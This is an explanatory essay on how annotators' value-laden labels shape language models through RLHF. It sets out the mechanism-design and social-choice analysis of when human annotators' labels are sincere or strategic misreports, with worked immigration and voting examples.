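# Sincere Value-Laden Labeling and Strategic Misreporting by Annotators

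## How annotators' labels shape a language model

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing, until the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. This training does not by itself produce an assistant that answers questions, stays civil and declines to help poison someone. To produce one, the developer adds a further phase called post-training. Much of post-training relies on judgments about the model's own outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether an answer is harmful. The people who make these judgments are annotators, and each judgment they record is a label.

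Anyone can check some labels, such as whether a reply has three paragraphs. A value-laden label depends on moral or political judgment as well as observable facts, so two careful people can read the same text and disagree. An annotator with strong convictions may then answer in line with them. Sometimes those convictions are exactly what the developer is paying to learn about, but sometimes they shift the model toward one person's politics, and the developer may never find out.

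### From a label to a model's behavior

The best-known way to shape a language model's behavior with labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The intuition, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So the developer takes a model that has learned to follow instructions, has it produce two answers to the same prompt, and asks an annotator to choose the better one.

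Annotators may be able to indicate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the researchers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training on them. One answer goes into the dataset as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Labels on single answers can end up in the same form, because a developer can pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one to the same prompt. "Chosen" means only that the annotator ranked that answer higher than the other, and both may be wrong or both fine.

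Next comes the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number, a score for how good an answer is. Its training relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

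$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that annotators made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores affects these probabilities, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 70 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the answers' reward scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, because the formula then gives a probability of 0.70. If 25 of those 70 had chosen B instead, the count would be 45 to 55, the best-fitting gap would fall to about −0.20, and the reward model would rank B above A. The calculation uses only the counts, so the result would be the same whatever the 25 annotators' reasons for choosing B.

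*Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), which argues for keeping annotators' disagreements on record, observes that the major public preference datasets have only one label for each comparison, either from a single annotator or from a consensus. With so few labels per comparison, the reward model has to generalize from one prompt to others like it, so a label about one immigration question can shift the scores of answers to many similar questions.

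In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. The reward model stands in for the annotators' judgment on answers that no human has read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. This training pushes the language model to reproduce whatever the labels contained, including the annotators' politics.

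### Who gives the labels now

Xu and colleagues recount that in the years before ChatGPT, large online crowds replaced domain experts as the usual source of labels. Experts are now labeling data for the leading models again. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 recruit coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists and place them on projects for companies like OpenAI and Meta. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models.

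Some of OpenAI's labeling projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that the news site 404 Media reviewed in September 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarizes 404 Media's findings. Among other tasks, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, for instance on whether the model flatters the user. Some earn up to $50 an hour, according to People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models*.

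AI graders now make a large share of the comparisons that human annotators used to make. The developer gives a language model the prompt, two answers and a written principle, and uses its choice as the label. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that people debated early on whether this worked well, but it eventually became the default. Price is an obvious reason. He estimates that one item of human preference data costs from one dollar to more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

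People outside the companies can't say exactly how far AI labels have replaced human ones. Lambert sums up the picture as "mixed" and calls the exact balance in the latest models unknown. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, while later and broader tests favor sending most items to an AI grader and the hard ones to people. The leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They also make some effort to keep it human, and contractors in the 404 Media report describe colleagues being removed for letting a chatbot do the rating.

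AI graders do not remove human values from the process either. In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that Lambert credits as the earliest documented large-scale use of AI preference labels, the grader compares answers against principles that people wrote. A contestable judgment about immigration then enters once, through whoever drafts the principle, instead of label by label through the annotators. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but high in bias. On a political question, that consistency could be useful, but it could also mean that the same bias affects every label.

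### An answer about immigration

Take a user who asks a chatbot whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. The model sets out the case for lower numbers, mentioning wages in some trades and the shortage of housing. It then sets out the case against, and leaves the decision to the user. An annotator has to mark this answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The developer expects "not harmful". She marks it "harmful", and she does so because of a political conviction: she thinks restriction is unjust and does not want a widely used chatbot to present it as one respectable option among others. (A colleague with the opposite politics could mark the same answer "harmful" for giving the case against restriction a hearing. The problem would be the same.)

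Her label can make the answer the rejected response in a training pair, with a refusal or a vaguer reply as the chosen one. One such label has very little effect, but if enough annotators share her conviction, the reward model will give low scores to even-handed answers about immigration, and the language model will move toward refusing the question or taking a side.

The developer sees the unexpected label but none of this reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgments under instructions, within a culture, with limited time and often about ambiguous material. It adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The label on the immigration answer could have come about in at least five different ways.

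The most mundane explanation for a wrong label is carelessness. The annotator was tired, skimmed the answer or hit the wrong key. Working conditions can encourage this. A freelance communications expert told bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

She may also have had no opinion, perhaps because she had never thought about whether such an answer does harm, but the form had only two boxes, so she ticked one. A five-point scale with a middle option lets an annotator rate two answers as equal, whereas Anthropic's eight-point scale had no middle, so every label favored one answer. Xu and colleagues regard ties as a real finding, cases in which the annotator genuinely prefers neither response, and a forced choice hides them.

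An annotator may also interpret a question differently from the developer who wrote it. "Harmful" might mean that the text helps someone commit a crime, that it insults a group, or that society would be worse off if millions of people read it. Xu and colleagues distinguish annotation errors, which include misunderstood instructions, from legitimate variation, which includes real ambiguity in the task. They concede that telling the two apart remains a practical challenge, and a loosely worded question about harm could involve either.

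An annotator may also label from sincere conviction, having paid attention, understood the question as the developer meant it, and come to believe that the true answer is "harmful". Honest disagreement of some kind is common. Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Those figures cover all kinds of preferences, including tastes in length and tone, so they do not measure how often politics was the cause.

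Finally, the label may be strategic. The annotator does not believe that the answer is harmful in the sense of the question, but she marks it "harmful" because she wants the model to stop giving answers like it. She can also mislabel it to protect her pay, if she suspects that reviewers will penalize anyone who marks such answers "not harmful". Deliberately false labels do occur. One contractor who has trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they either choose at random or purposely pick the worst output, according to International Business Times. This is a single anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common the practice is, and the contractor mentions guilt about the work rather than any political aim.

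An annotator with a political conviction could have arrived at the label in more than one of these ways. The annotator in the example may sincerely think the answer harmful, may be using a broader definition of harm than the developer's, or may be misreporting their judgment to influence the model, and the dataset looks identical in all three cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that when annotators' preferences differ, choices between two responses cannot reveal how those preferences are distributed, whereas rankings of three or more can. Pairwise data are therefore also unlikely to reveal why an individual annotator chose a particular label.

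### What the label is for

Even if a developer knew exactly what an annotator was thinking, it would not know whether to keep her label until it had chosen an alignment target, meaning what the trained model is supposed to match. There are three possible targets.

A preference target means that the model should match what annotators, or the population they represent, actually prefer. Labels then work like answers to an opinion survey.

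Under a policy target, the model should match a standard that the developer has written for annotators to apply. Like a referee, the annotator enforces the rules whether or not she would have chosen them.

Under an idealized target, the model should match what people would value if they were better informed and had reflected, or what is in fact right. A label is then evidence about that answer, and an annotator who labels sincerely can still be mistaken.

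Researchers and companies do not always say whether they want labels to capture people's preferences or to apply a policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from a population's preferences, so its notation already makes preferences the target. OpenAI's labeling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, which looks much more like a policy. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the specification its annotators received, because the companies do not disclose that part of the process.

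An annotator who marks the immigration answer "harmful" out of conviction may be giving the developer the signal it wanted or manipulating that signal, depending on what the labels are meant to measure and whether she believes her own label.

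## What makes a label sincere or strategic

Economists take their exact definition of misreporting from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules for auctions, elections and other situations in which people have information about themselves that others can't see. Each person has a private "type", the information or preference that the rule depends on, and sends a "report", which may or may not match it. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, a bidder's type is the most she would pay, and her report is her bid. If she would pay $100 but bids $80, she has misreported. The term is not a criticism, since a low bid may be sensible.

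*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to annotators. In its model, an annotator's type is her true reward function, a private score for every answer the language model could give. She labels truthfully if she chooses between answers with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for those scores, and she misreports if she labels as though she had different scores. Under that formula even a truthful annotator sometimes chooses the answer she likes less, so only a pattern of choices can be a misreport, not a single odd one. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose this definition to avoid confusing manipulation with an annotator correcting her own random slips.

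In the same model, the reward function also measures how much the annotator likes the finished language model. This is suitable when a developer asks annotators which answers they would want to get, but poorly suited to a question such as "Is this text harmful?", because someone can think a text is harmless and still want the language model to stop producing it.

Judging a claim to be true and wanting a group to accept it are different attitudes. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) illustrates this with an oil company owner who judges that CO2 emissions lead to global warming but would prefer that his group deny it, because taxes on emissions will go up if the group affirms it. Whether the two attitudes coincide in a particular case is an empirical question. They do coincide for someone who wants the group to reach the truth and trusts her own judgment.

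### Verdict, policy reading and wish

An annotator has at least three private attitudes that could serve as her type. One is her own judgment of whether the text is harmful. Another is her judgment of whether it counts as harmful under the developer's written rules, as she understands them. She may also want the trained model to behave a certain way, such as to stop producing text like this.

Suppose an annotator objects to an even-handed answer about immigration, and the developer's guidelines call a text harmful only if it helps someone injure people or insults a group. She judges the answer harmful because she thinks it makes an injustice look respectable. She reads the guidelines as calling it not harmful, since it helps nobody injure anyone and insults no group. She also wants the model to stop giving the answer, which is a reason to tick "harmful". If she does, the label matches her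 own judgment and what she wants the model to do, but not her reading of the guidelines.

An annotator might share a colleague's reading and her verdict that an answer is harmful, but fear that the chatbot will become too cautious to discuss politics. He marks the answer "not harmful" because he wants the model to keep giving it. His label fits his reading and his wish but misreports his verdict.

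A label is sincere if it states what the annotator believes is the true answer to the question as she understands it, so the attitude it should express depends on the question. If the developer asks for her own opinion, the sincere answer is her verdict. If the developer asks her to apply the guidelines, the sincere answer is her reading of them, and labeling a response "harmful" is a misreport if she thinks the guidelines don't count it as harmful. Her wishes determine the sincere answer only when the developer asks about them, for instance by asking which answer she would want a chatbot to give.

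The phrase "as she understands it" also covers an annotator who never opened the guidelines and takes "harmful" in its everyday sense. She is sincere when she marks the immigration answer "harmful", because she has not misrepresented anything, though her label may be useless to the developer.

Annotators may also give insincere labels without trying to influence the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that an annotator who pays attention chooses between two answers on their merits, while one who doesn't chooses each with probability one half. Someone who would pick answer A 90% of the time when attentive, but pays attention to only half the items, will pick A 70% of the time overall. The paper says annotators may choose their level of care strategically, in response to how the company organizes the work. Someone who clicks at random to finish more items an hour doesn't believe her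 labels, but she may not care what the model learns from them.

### Opportunity and motive

Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to manipulate, which everyday talk conflates. A person has an opportunity when she disagrees with the group's answer to some question and could bring that answer into line with her own by changing what she reports. Such opportunities depend only on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's answers into one. Her incentive also depends on her motives. In *Strategic Behavior in JA*, a set of lecture slides on judgment aggregation, Botan (2019) defines a person as having an incentive to manipulate when some false set of answers would lead to a group outcome that she prefers to the one her true answers produce.

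Dietrich and List illustrate this with a university committee. Under its rules, a candidate deserves tenure if and only if she is good at teaching and good at research. The three members vote on teaching and on research, and the tenure decision follows logically from the results. Content moderation could work the same way. Suppose a chatbot has written a satirical sketch set at a border crossing, and the developer's guidelines call a text harmful if and only if it targets people for their nationality and demeans people. Three annotators answer those two premise questions. Software takes the majority answer to each and computes the verdict.

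| | Targets people for their nationality? | Demeans people? | Harmful under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Group | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (computed) |

Person 2 thinks the sketch makes fun of a nationality, but too gently to demean anyone. Person 3 finds it demeaning but thinks it mocks the border officials, whatever their nationality. Neither thinks the sketch is harmful under the guidelines, but each premise wins by two votes to one, so the software returns "harmful".

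If Person 2 falsely answers "no" to the question about nationality, that premise gets one yes and two noes, so it fails, and the computed verdict changes from "harmful" to "not harmful". He doesn't need to know how the others will answer, because a "no" on a premise can never push the verdict toward "harmful". Person 3 can do the same with the question about demeaning people.

Whether Person 2 lies depends on what he cares about. Dietrich and List call people "outcome-oriented" if they care only that the group's conclusion matches their own, and "reason-oriented" if they care only that the group's answers on the premises match theirs. Person 2 has reason to lie if he is outcome-oriented, but if he is reason-oriented, lying would defeat his purpose, because he believes that the sketch does target a nationality and his lie would make the group deny it. For reason-oriented people, voting on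 premises is strategyproof, meaning that none of them can gain by misreporting. Dietrich and List leave the question of which motive is more common to empirical research. They note that advocates of deliberative democracy often expect people to care about reasons, while economists assume that in many settings people care about outcomes.

An annotator with a political agenda could be either. Dietrich and List point out that people have reason to care about the premises when the group's answers to them set precedents. Annotators could have a similar reason if the developer trains the model on the premise answers as well as the verdicts. Person 2's lie would then help teach the model that mocking a nationality doesn't count as targeting one. A partisan who cares about what the model learns might answer the premise truthfully and accept a verdict she dislikes on one sketch.

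Person 2 may only want a correct verdict. Two of the three annotators sincerely think the sketch is not harmful, and his lie makes the group's verdict match their view. But his answer is still a strategic misreport, because he believes it is false and gave it to change what the model learns. Whether it did any damage is a separate question that depends on whether the developer wanted the annotators' overall verdicts or their answers to the two questions.

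If the developer asked only whether the sketch is harmful, the group would say no by two to one, and nobody could get a verdict they liked better by lying. But the developer wouldn't learn the group's reasons. Dietrich and List prove that if people are outcome-oriented, asking for reasons and asking only for the verdict lead to the same verdict once everyone gives the answers that serve them best. For the border sketch, persons 2 and 3 would each deny both premises, so a developer who asked for reasons would get the same verdict and a false record of the reasons for it.

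A cleverer rule would not entirely remove the problem. Dietrich and List show that, for linked questions like these, a rule must copy the answers of one fixed person if it meets four conditions: it accepts any consistent set of answers from each person, always returns a complete and consistent set for the group, can return either answer to each question, and never offers an opportunity to manipulate.

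### Thinking about the trained model

To lie usefully, Person 2 had to think about what would happen to his answer. But research on how people label the behavior of machines suggests that thinking about the model, rather than only about the text, isn't enough to distinguish a manipulator from an honest annotator.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a quick route along the edge of a cliff or a slower one well away from it. An annotator sees a clip of each and chooses the better one. If the car will drive perfectly after training, she should prefer the cliff road. If it will imitate the clip imperfectly, her preference for the cliff road could send it over the edge. She can't give a useful answer without considering what the trained car will be able to do.

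Their preference model builds this in. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but the score of a clip depends on the annotator's beliefs about the car:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$ is the advantage of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, meaning how much better that action is than what the car would do there on average, if it drives as well as the annotator believes. The factor $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later steps less weight, and $\alpha$ sets how closely her choices follow the scores. Dandekar and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with noiseless preferences, if the annotator misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a misjudgment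 of 3 points lowers the reward by at most 10.

One experiment tested whether accurate beliefs about an agent help annotators train it, using simulated annotators and an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and the annotators' beliefs about that fraction could be right or wrong. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.36 with annotators who knew this and −8.45 with annotators who assumed it never did. When it moved at random 10% of the time, the average return was higher with annotators who assumed it never did (3.11) than with annotators who knew the true rate (1.47). Accurate beliefs gave the highest return when the agent moved at random 0%, 30% or 50% of the time, so in this experiment they usually helped, but not always.

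Human annotators appear to take a machine's abilities into account. Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake smoothly, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing a quicker maneuver with a more cautious one, all of them legal. After attention checks and balancing, the researchers analyzed 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. Driving is very different from political text, so the size of the effect might not carry over, but the study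 is reasonable evidence that what people believe about a machine can change how they label its behavior.

Participants in that study could produce the effect without lying. They were told in the instructions that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car, so thinking about the trained car was part of answering the question. Dandekar and colleagues use the word "manipulation" to describe how developers might steer annotators' labels by showing them an unrepresentative picture of the model.

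The better way to tell a sincere label from a strategic one is to ask whether the annotator's thoughts about the model help her answer the question or replace the answer. An annotator might compare a detailed reply about drug doses with a vaguer one that refers the user to a pharmacist, and expect the model to copy the detailed reply's confident manner and get other doses wrong. If the developer has asked which reply the model should learn from, she can sincerely choose the vaguer one. If it has asked which reply contains more accurate information, and she knows that the detailed one does, choosing the vaguer one is a misreport. A defender of the simple view could instead distinguish annotators by their goals: the annotator on the cliff road only makes a prediction and shares the developer's goal of getting the car home, whereas a political annotator brings a goal of her own. But a developer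 who wants to know what people prefer is asking for those goals.

People's wishes, like their predictions, can change their behavior. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, some from people and some from an AI. Those told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than a control group did.

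A second experiment added people who learned that only others would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training it for themselves, and both groups did so more often than the controls. The bonus was only 5% of the payout from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people's choices while training an AI don't necessarily match their baseline preferences. That doesn't make the choices false, because accepting or rejecting money is an action, and the participants never claimed they would have done the same if they hadn't been training an AI. Data from the training group would mislead a developer who wants to predict how people bargain with each other, but it might be better than the control group's data for learning how people think a machine ought to divide money.

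The follow-up studies make calculated manipulation look even less likely. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers invited participants to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train anything. People who had earlier trained the AI still kept up their changed behavior, which the researchers describe as a habit. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) gave people the chance to train an AI that would later respond to proposals. Accepting low offers would have increased participants' present and future earnings, but they rejected them. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. That inference is a little hasty, since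 a deliberate person who cared more about fairness than about a few cents would have done the same.

Asking whether an annotator would give the same label if she knew the developer would delete it does not reliably identify strategic labels. The cliff-road annotator fails this test, because with no car to train she has no reason to avoid the quicker road. People in the ultimatum game may fail it too. Some strategic annotators would pass, including those who misreport out of habit. A label can also be sincere when a wish caused it. An annotator who badly wants the model to stop discussing immigration may talk herself into thinking that the discussion is harmful, and her label is then sincere because she believes it when she gives it.

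### Sincere or not, on target or not

A label is "on target" if it is the one required by the alignment target, which is what the developer is trying to match, for that item. Sincerity depends instead on how the label relates to the annotator's belief, so a label can be sincere without being on target, or the reverse. The table shows how all four combinations can arise from the even-handed answer about immigration. In it, "the guidelines" are the narrow ones described earlier, under which the answer is not harmful. The label "harmful" appears in three of the four cells.

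| | On target | Off target |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | The developer wants to learn what annotators themselves consider harmful. She considers the answer harmful and marks it "harmful". | The developer wants annotators to apply the guidelines. She takes "harmful" to mean bad for society, believes that the answer is, and marks it "harmful". |
| **Insincere** | The developer wants annotators to apply the guidelines. She misreads them and believes that they make the answer harmful, but marks it "not harmful" because she fears that reviewers will dock her pay. | The developer wants annotators to apply the guidelines. She knows that they make the answer "not harmful", but marks it "harmful" so that the model will stop giving it. |

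## When the goal is to learn what annotators prefer

A polling firm that asks people about immigration keeps the answers of those who feel strongly about it. A developer who wants to learn what annotators prefer should do the same, because many people's preferences about how a chatbot discusses immigration come from their politics. If an annotator prefers a refusal to an even-handed answer, the developer is paying to learn that. Discarding her label as political would give the developer a false picture of what people want.

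When the goal is to learn what annotators prefer, manipulation means misstating one's own preference. An annotator might exaggerate a preference. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, so someone who scored an answer two points lower than she thought it deserved would have cut its mean by 0.4. An annotator might also report a preference she doesn't have, by choosing an answer she likes less. This can benefit her because of the way training combines comparisons.

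### Comparisons as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that influences annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, because developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. The reward model gives each answer a single score even when annotators disagree, so training must combine their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

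For a set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, they define the Borda count of an answer $a$ as

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. The reward model gives one answer a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and a penalty on extreme scores. No real project meets all of these conditions, so the match is only approximate in practice. It remains the standard reading, though: An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, repeat that preference training implements Borda even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

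Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have the same incentive. Suppose five annotators compare three answers to the question about immigration. Answer A is even-handed, answer B argues for admitting more immigrants, and answer C is a refusal. Three annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The other two want more immigration and rank B first, A second and C third. The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins if every annotator compares every pair.

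| | A (even-handed) | B (for more immigration) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two report B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| The other three respond with A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

With honest labels, A, the even-handed answer, leads. The two annotators already choose B over A, so they can do nothing more for B in that comparison. But they can falsely choose C, the refusal, over A. This takes two wins from A and puts B in front, although three of the five annotators still prefer A to B. The two sincerely believe that B is better than A and say so in both sets of data, and they lie only about how A compares with C. If the other three retaliate by ranking C above B, A leads again, but C, which all five liked least, now beats B.

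Two other annotators might sincerely rank B first, C second and A third because they think presenting restriction as respectable is worse than saying nothing. Their labels would be identical to the false ones in the second row. When the goal is to learn what annotators prefer, the developer should count these sincere labels in full, but it can't distinguish them from the false ones.

Elections produce similar cases. Voting in the other party's primary to help a weak candidate win is a familiar tactic. But Holbo (2016), in *The Ethics of Non-strategic Voting (That Looks Like Strategic Voting)*, quotes an account of Texans in 2008 who asked for both parties' primary ballots. Some of them simply wanted a general election between John McCain and Hillary Clinton.

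Siththaranjan and colleagues partly address this by training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their method, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when it trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% on both together. The drop on the mixed data shows that the method detected that people were judging by different standards. It would also flag disagreement over the immigration answers, but it would treat the sincere pair and the lying pair alike.

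Comparisons also leave out how much people care, which can give even a fair-minded annotator a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose one point each because they find the information a nuisance, while the other 20% gain ten points each. Mentioning the grant then brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. A low-income annotator who ranked rival answers falsely low might move the chatbot toward the more useful behavior. But anyone with an intense preference could do the same, and Siththaranjan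 and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When both sides exaggerate

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that misreports by partisans on both sides will cancel out. The paper studies a proposal for using data from the Moral Machine, an online project in which millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car crash. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a vector, a list of weights on features of the outcomes. A car would then choose the outcome that scores higher under the average of everyone's vectors.

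The model has two groups, a majority and a minority, and members of the same group share a vector. Only a vector's direction matters, so the angle between the two groups' vectors measures their disagreement. Groups at 90 degrees disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes, and groups at 150 degrees disagree on five-sixths of them. Feffer and colleagues reach four results, two for honest reporting and two for strategic reporting.

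If everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and it wins even less as the groups move further apart. In this model, a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputed cases if the groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, but only about 12.5% at 150 degrees. This happens because strongly opposed vectors partly cancel, leaving an average that points mostly in the majority's direction.

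If both groups report strategically, a stable outcome may not exist. Stable here means a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which neither group could do better by changing its report alone. With a minority share of $\alpha$, there is one only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

$$180^\circ - \arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

That limit is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and about 125 degrees for a 45% minority. Beyond it, at least one group always has a reason to revise its report.

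When a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every disputed case, because it can choose a report that pulls the average exactly onto its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. A 30% minority at 90 degrees therefore goes from winning about a quarter of disputes to winning none. In equilibrium, the minority always reports a vector at 90 degrees to the majority's true one. A minority whose true vector is 40 degrees away exaggerates its disagreement, while one at 150 degrees plays it down to avoid being canceled out.

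Feffer and colleagues argue informally that none of this requires collusion, as long as people know roughly where the average points and how large each group is. Annotators rarely know that much. Reward models also don't average vectors, so the percentages would not carry over to them, though Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that switching to Borda would not necessarily help. Within the model, taking a median would not help the minority, because the majority would win every dispute even if everyone reported honestly. Drawing one person at random and applying that person's preferences to everyone would work better, because nobody could gain by lying and a 30% minority would have a 30% chance of getting its way. But Feffer and colleagues cite objections that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn.

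### Wanting an answer for oneself or for everyone

An annotator asked which answer she prefers could choose the one she would like to receive or the one she would like everyone to receive. She might want an even-handed answer about immigration for herself, because she trusts her own judgment, but not want a chatbot to give it to millions of strangers. Both are real preferences, so a developer who wants to learn what annotators prefer still has to decide which kind to learn.

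The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in 1977, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the debate that followed. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an external preference concerns what other people get. Dworkin's example is a white applicant who favors keeping black students out of a law school. His preference is personal if he wants the policy because it improves his own chances, and external if he wants it because he has contempt for black people.

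Dworkin argued that anyone who adds up preferences to decide what is best for society should ignore external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should have. He called counting them a form of double counting, because a person's chances then depend on how much others respect him or his way of life, as well as on what they want for themselves. If a chatbot is trained on external preferences, what a user gets to read depends partly on what strangers think people like him should read.

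The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, since it ignores something their holders want. Dworkin later explained that "double counting" had only summarized his argument. His fuller argument considered a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Dworkin said that a theory that weighs everyone's preferences equally implies that this view is wrong, so it cannot treat the Nazi's wish as one more preference to satisfy.

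Chang doubts that this shows a contradiction. Someone can think a political theory false and still count the preferences of its believers, as the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell do. He also points out that the argument would exclude every political preference based on a rival theory, including egalitarian ones. But Chang agrees that external preferences should not count against other people. He would still count personal preferences that have moral origins, such as the wish not to encounter pornography. By that standard, an annotator's principled wish that a chatbot not tell her ethnic jokes counts, but her wish that it never tell them to anyone else does not.

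The line between personal and external preferences is hard to draw for a chatbot. An immigrant may care what it tells her neighbors about immigrants because that could affect how those neighbors treat her. Her preference is about the answers other people get, but decent treatment is plausibly a good she enjoys herself. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good", and that a broad enough definition would turn every external preference into a personal one. A developer who discarded all preferences about what others read would lose some that matter a great deal to the people who hold them.

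The economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that respecting private choices can conflict even with a unanimous preference. He starts from the idea that whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, whatever the majority prefers. His best-known example, as Chang retells it, has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read it, and the lewd man would like to. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, the prude because he doesn't want the lewd man to enjoy it, and the lewd man because he would enjoy shocking the prude.

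If each man may decide whether he reads the book, then the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking is circular. If the book were instead a chatbot that writes explicit stories, a developer who used these two men as annotators would find that both would rather give the stories to the prude than to the lewd man.

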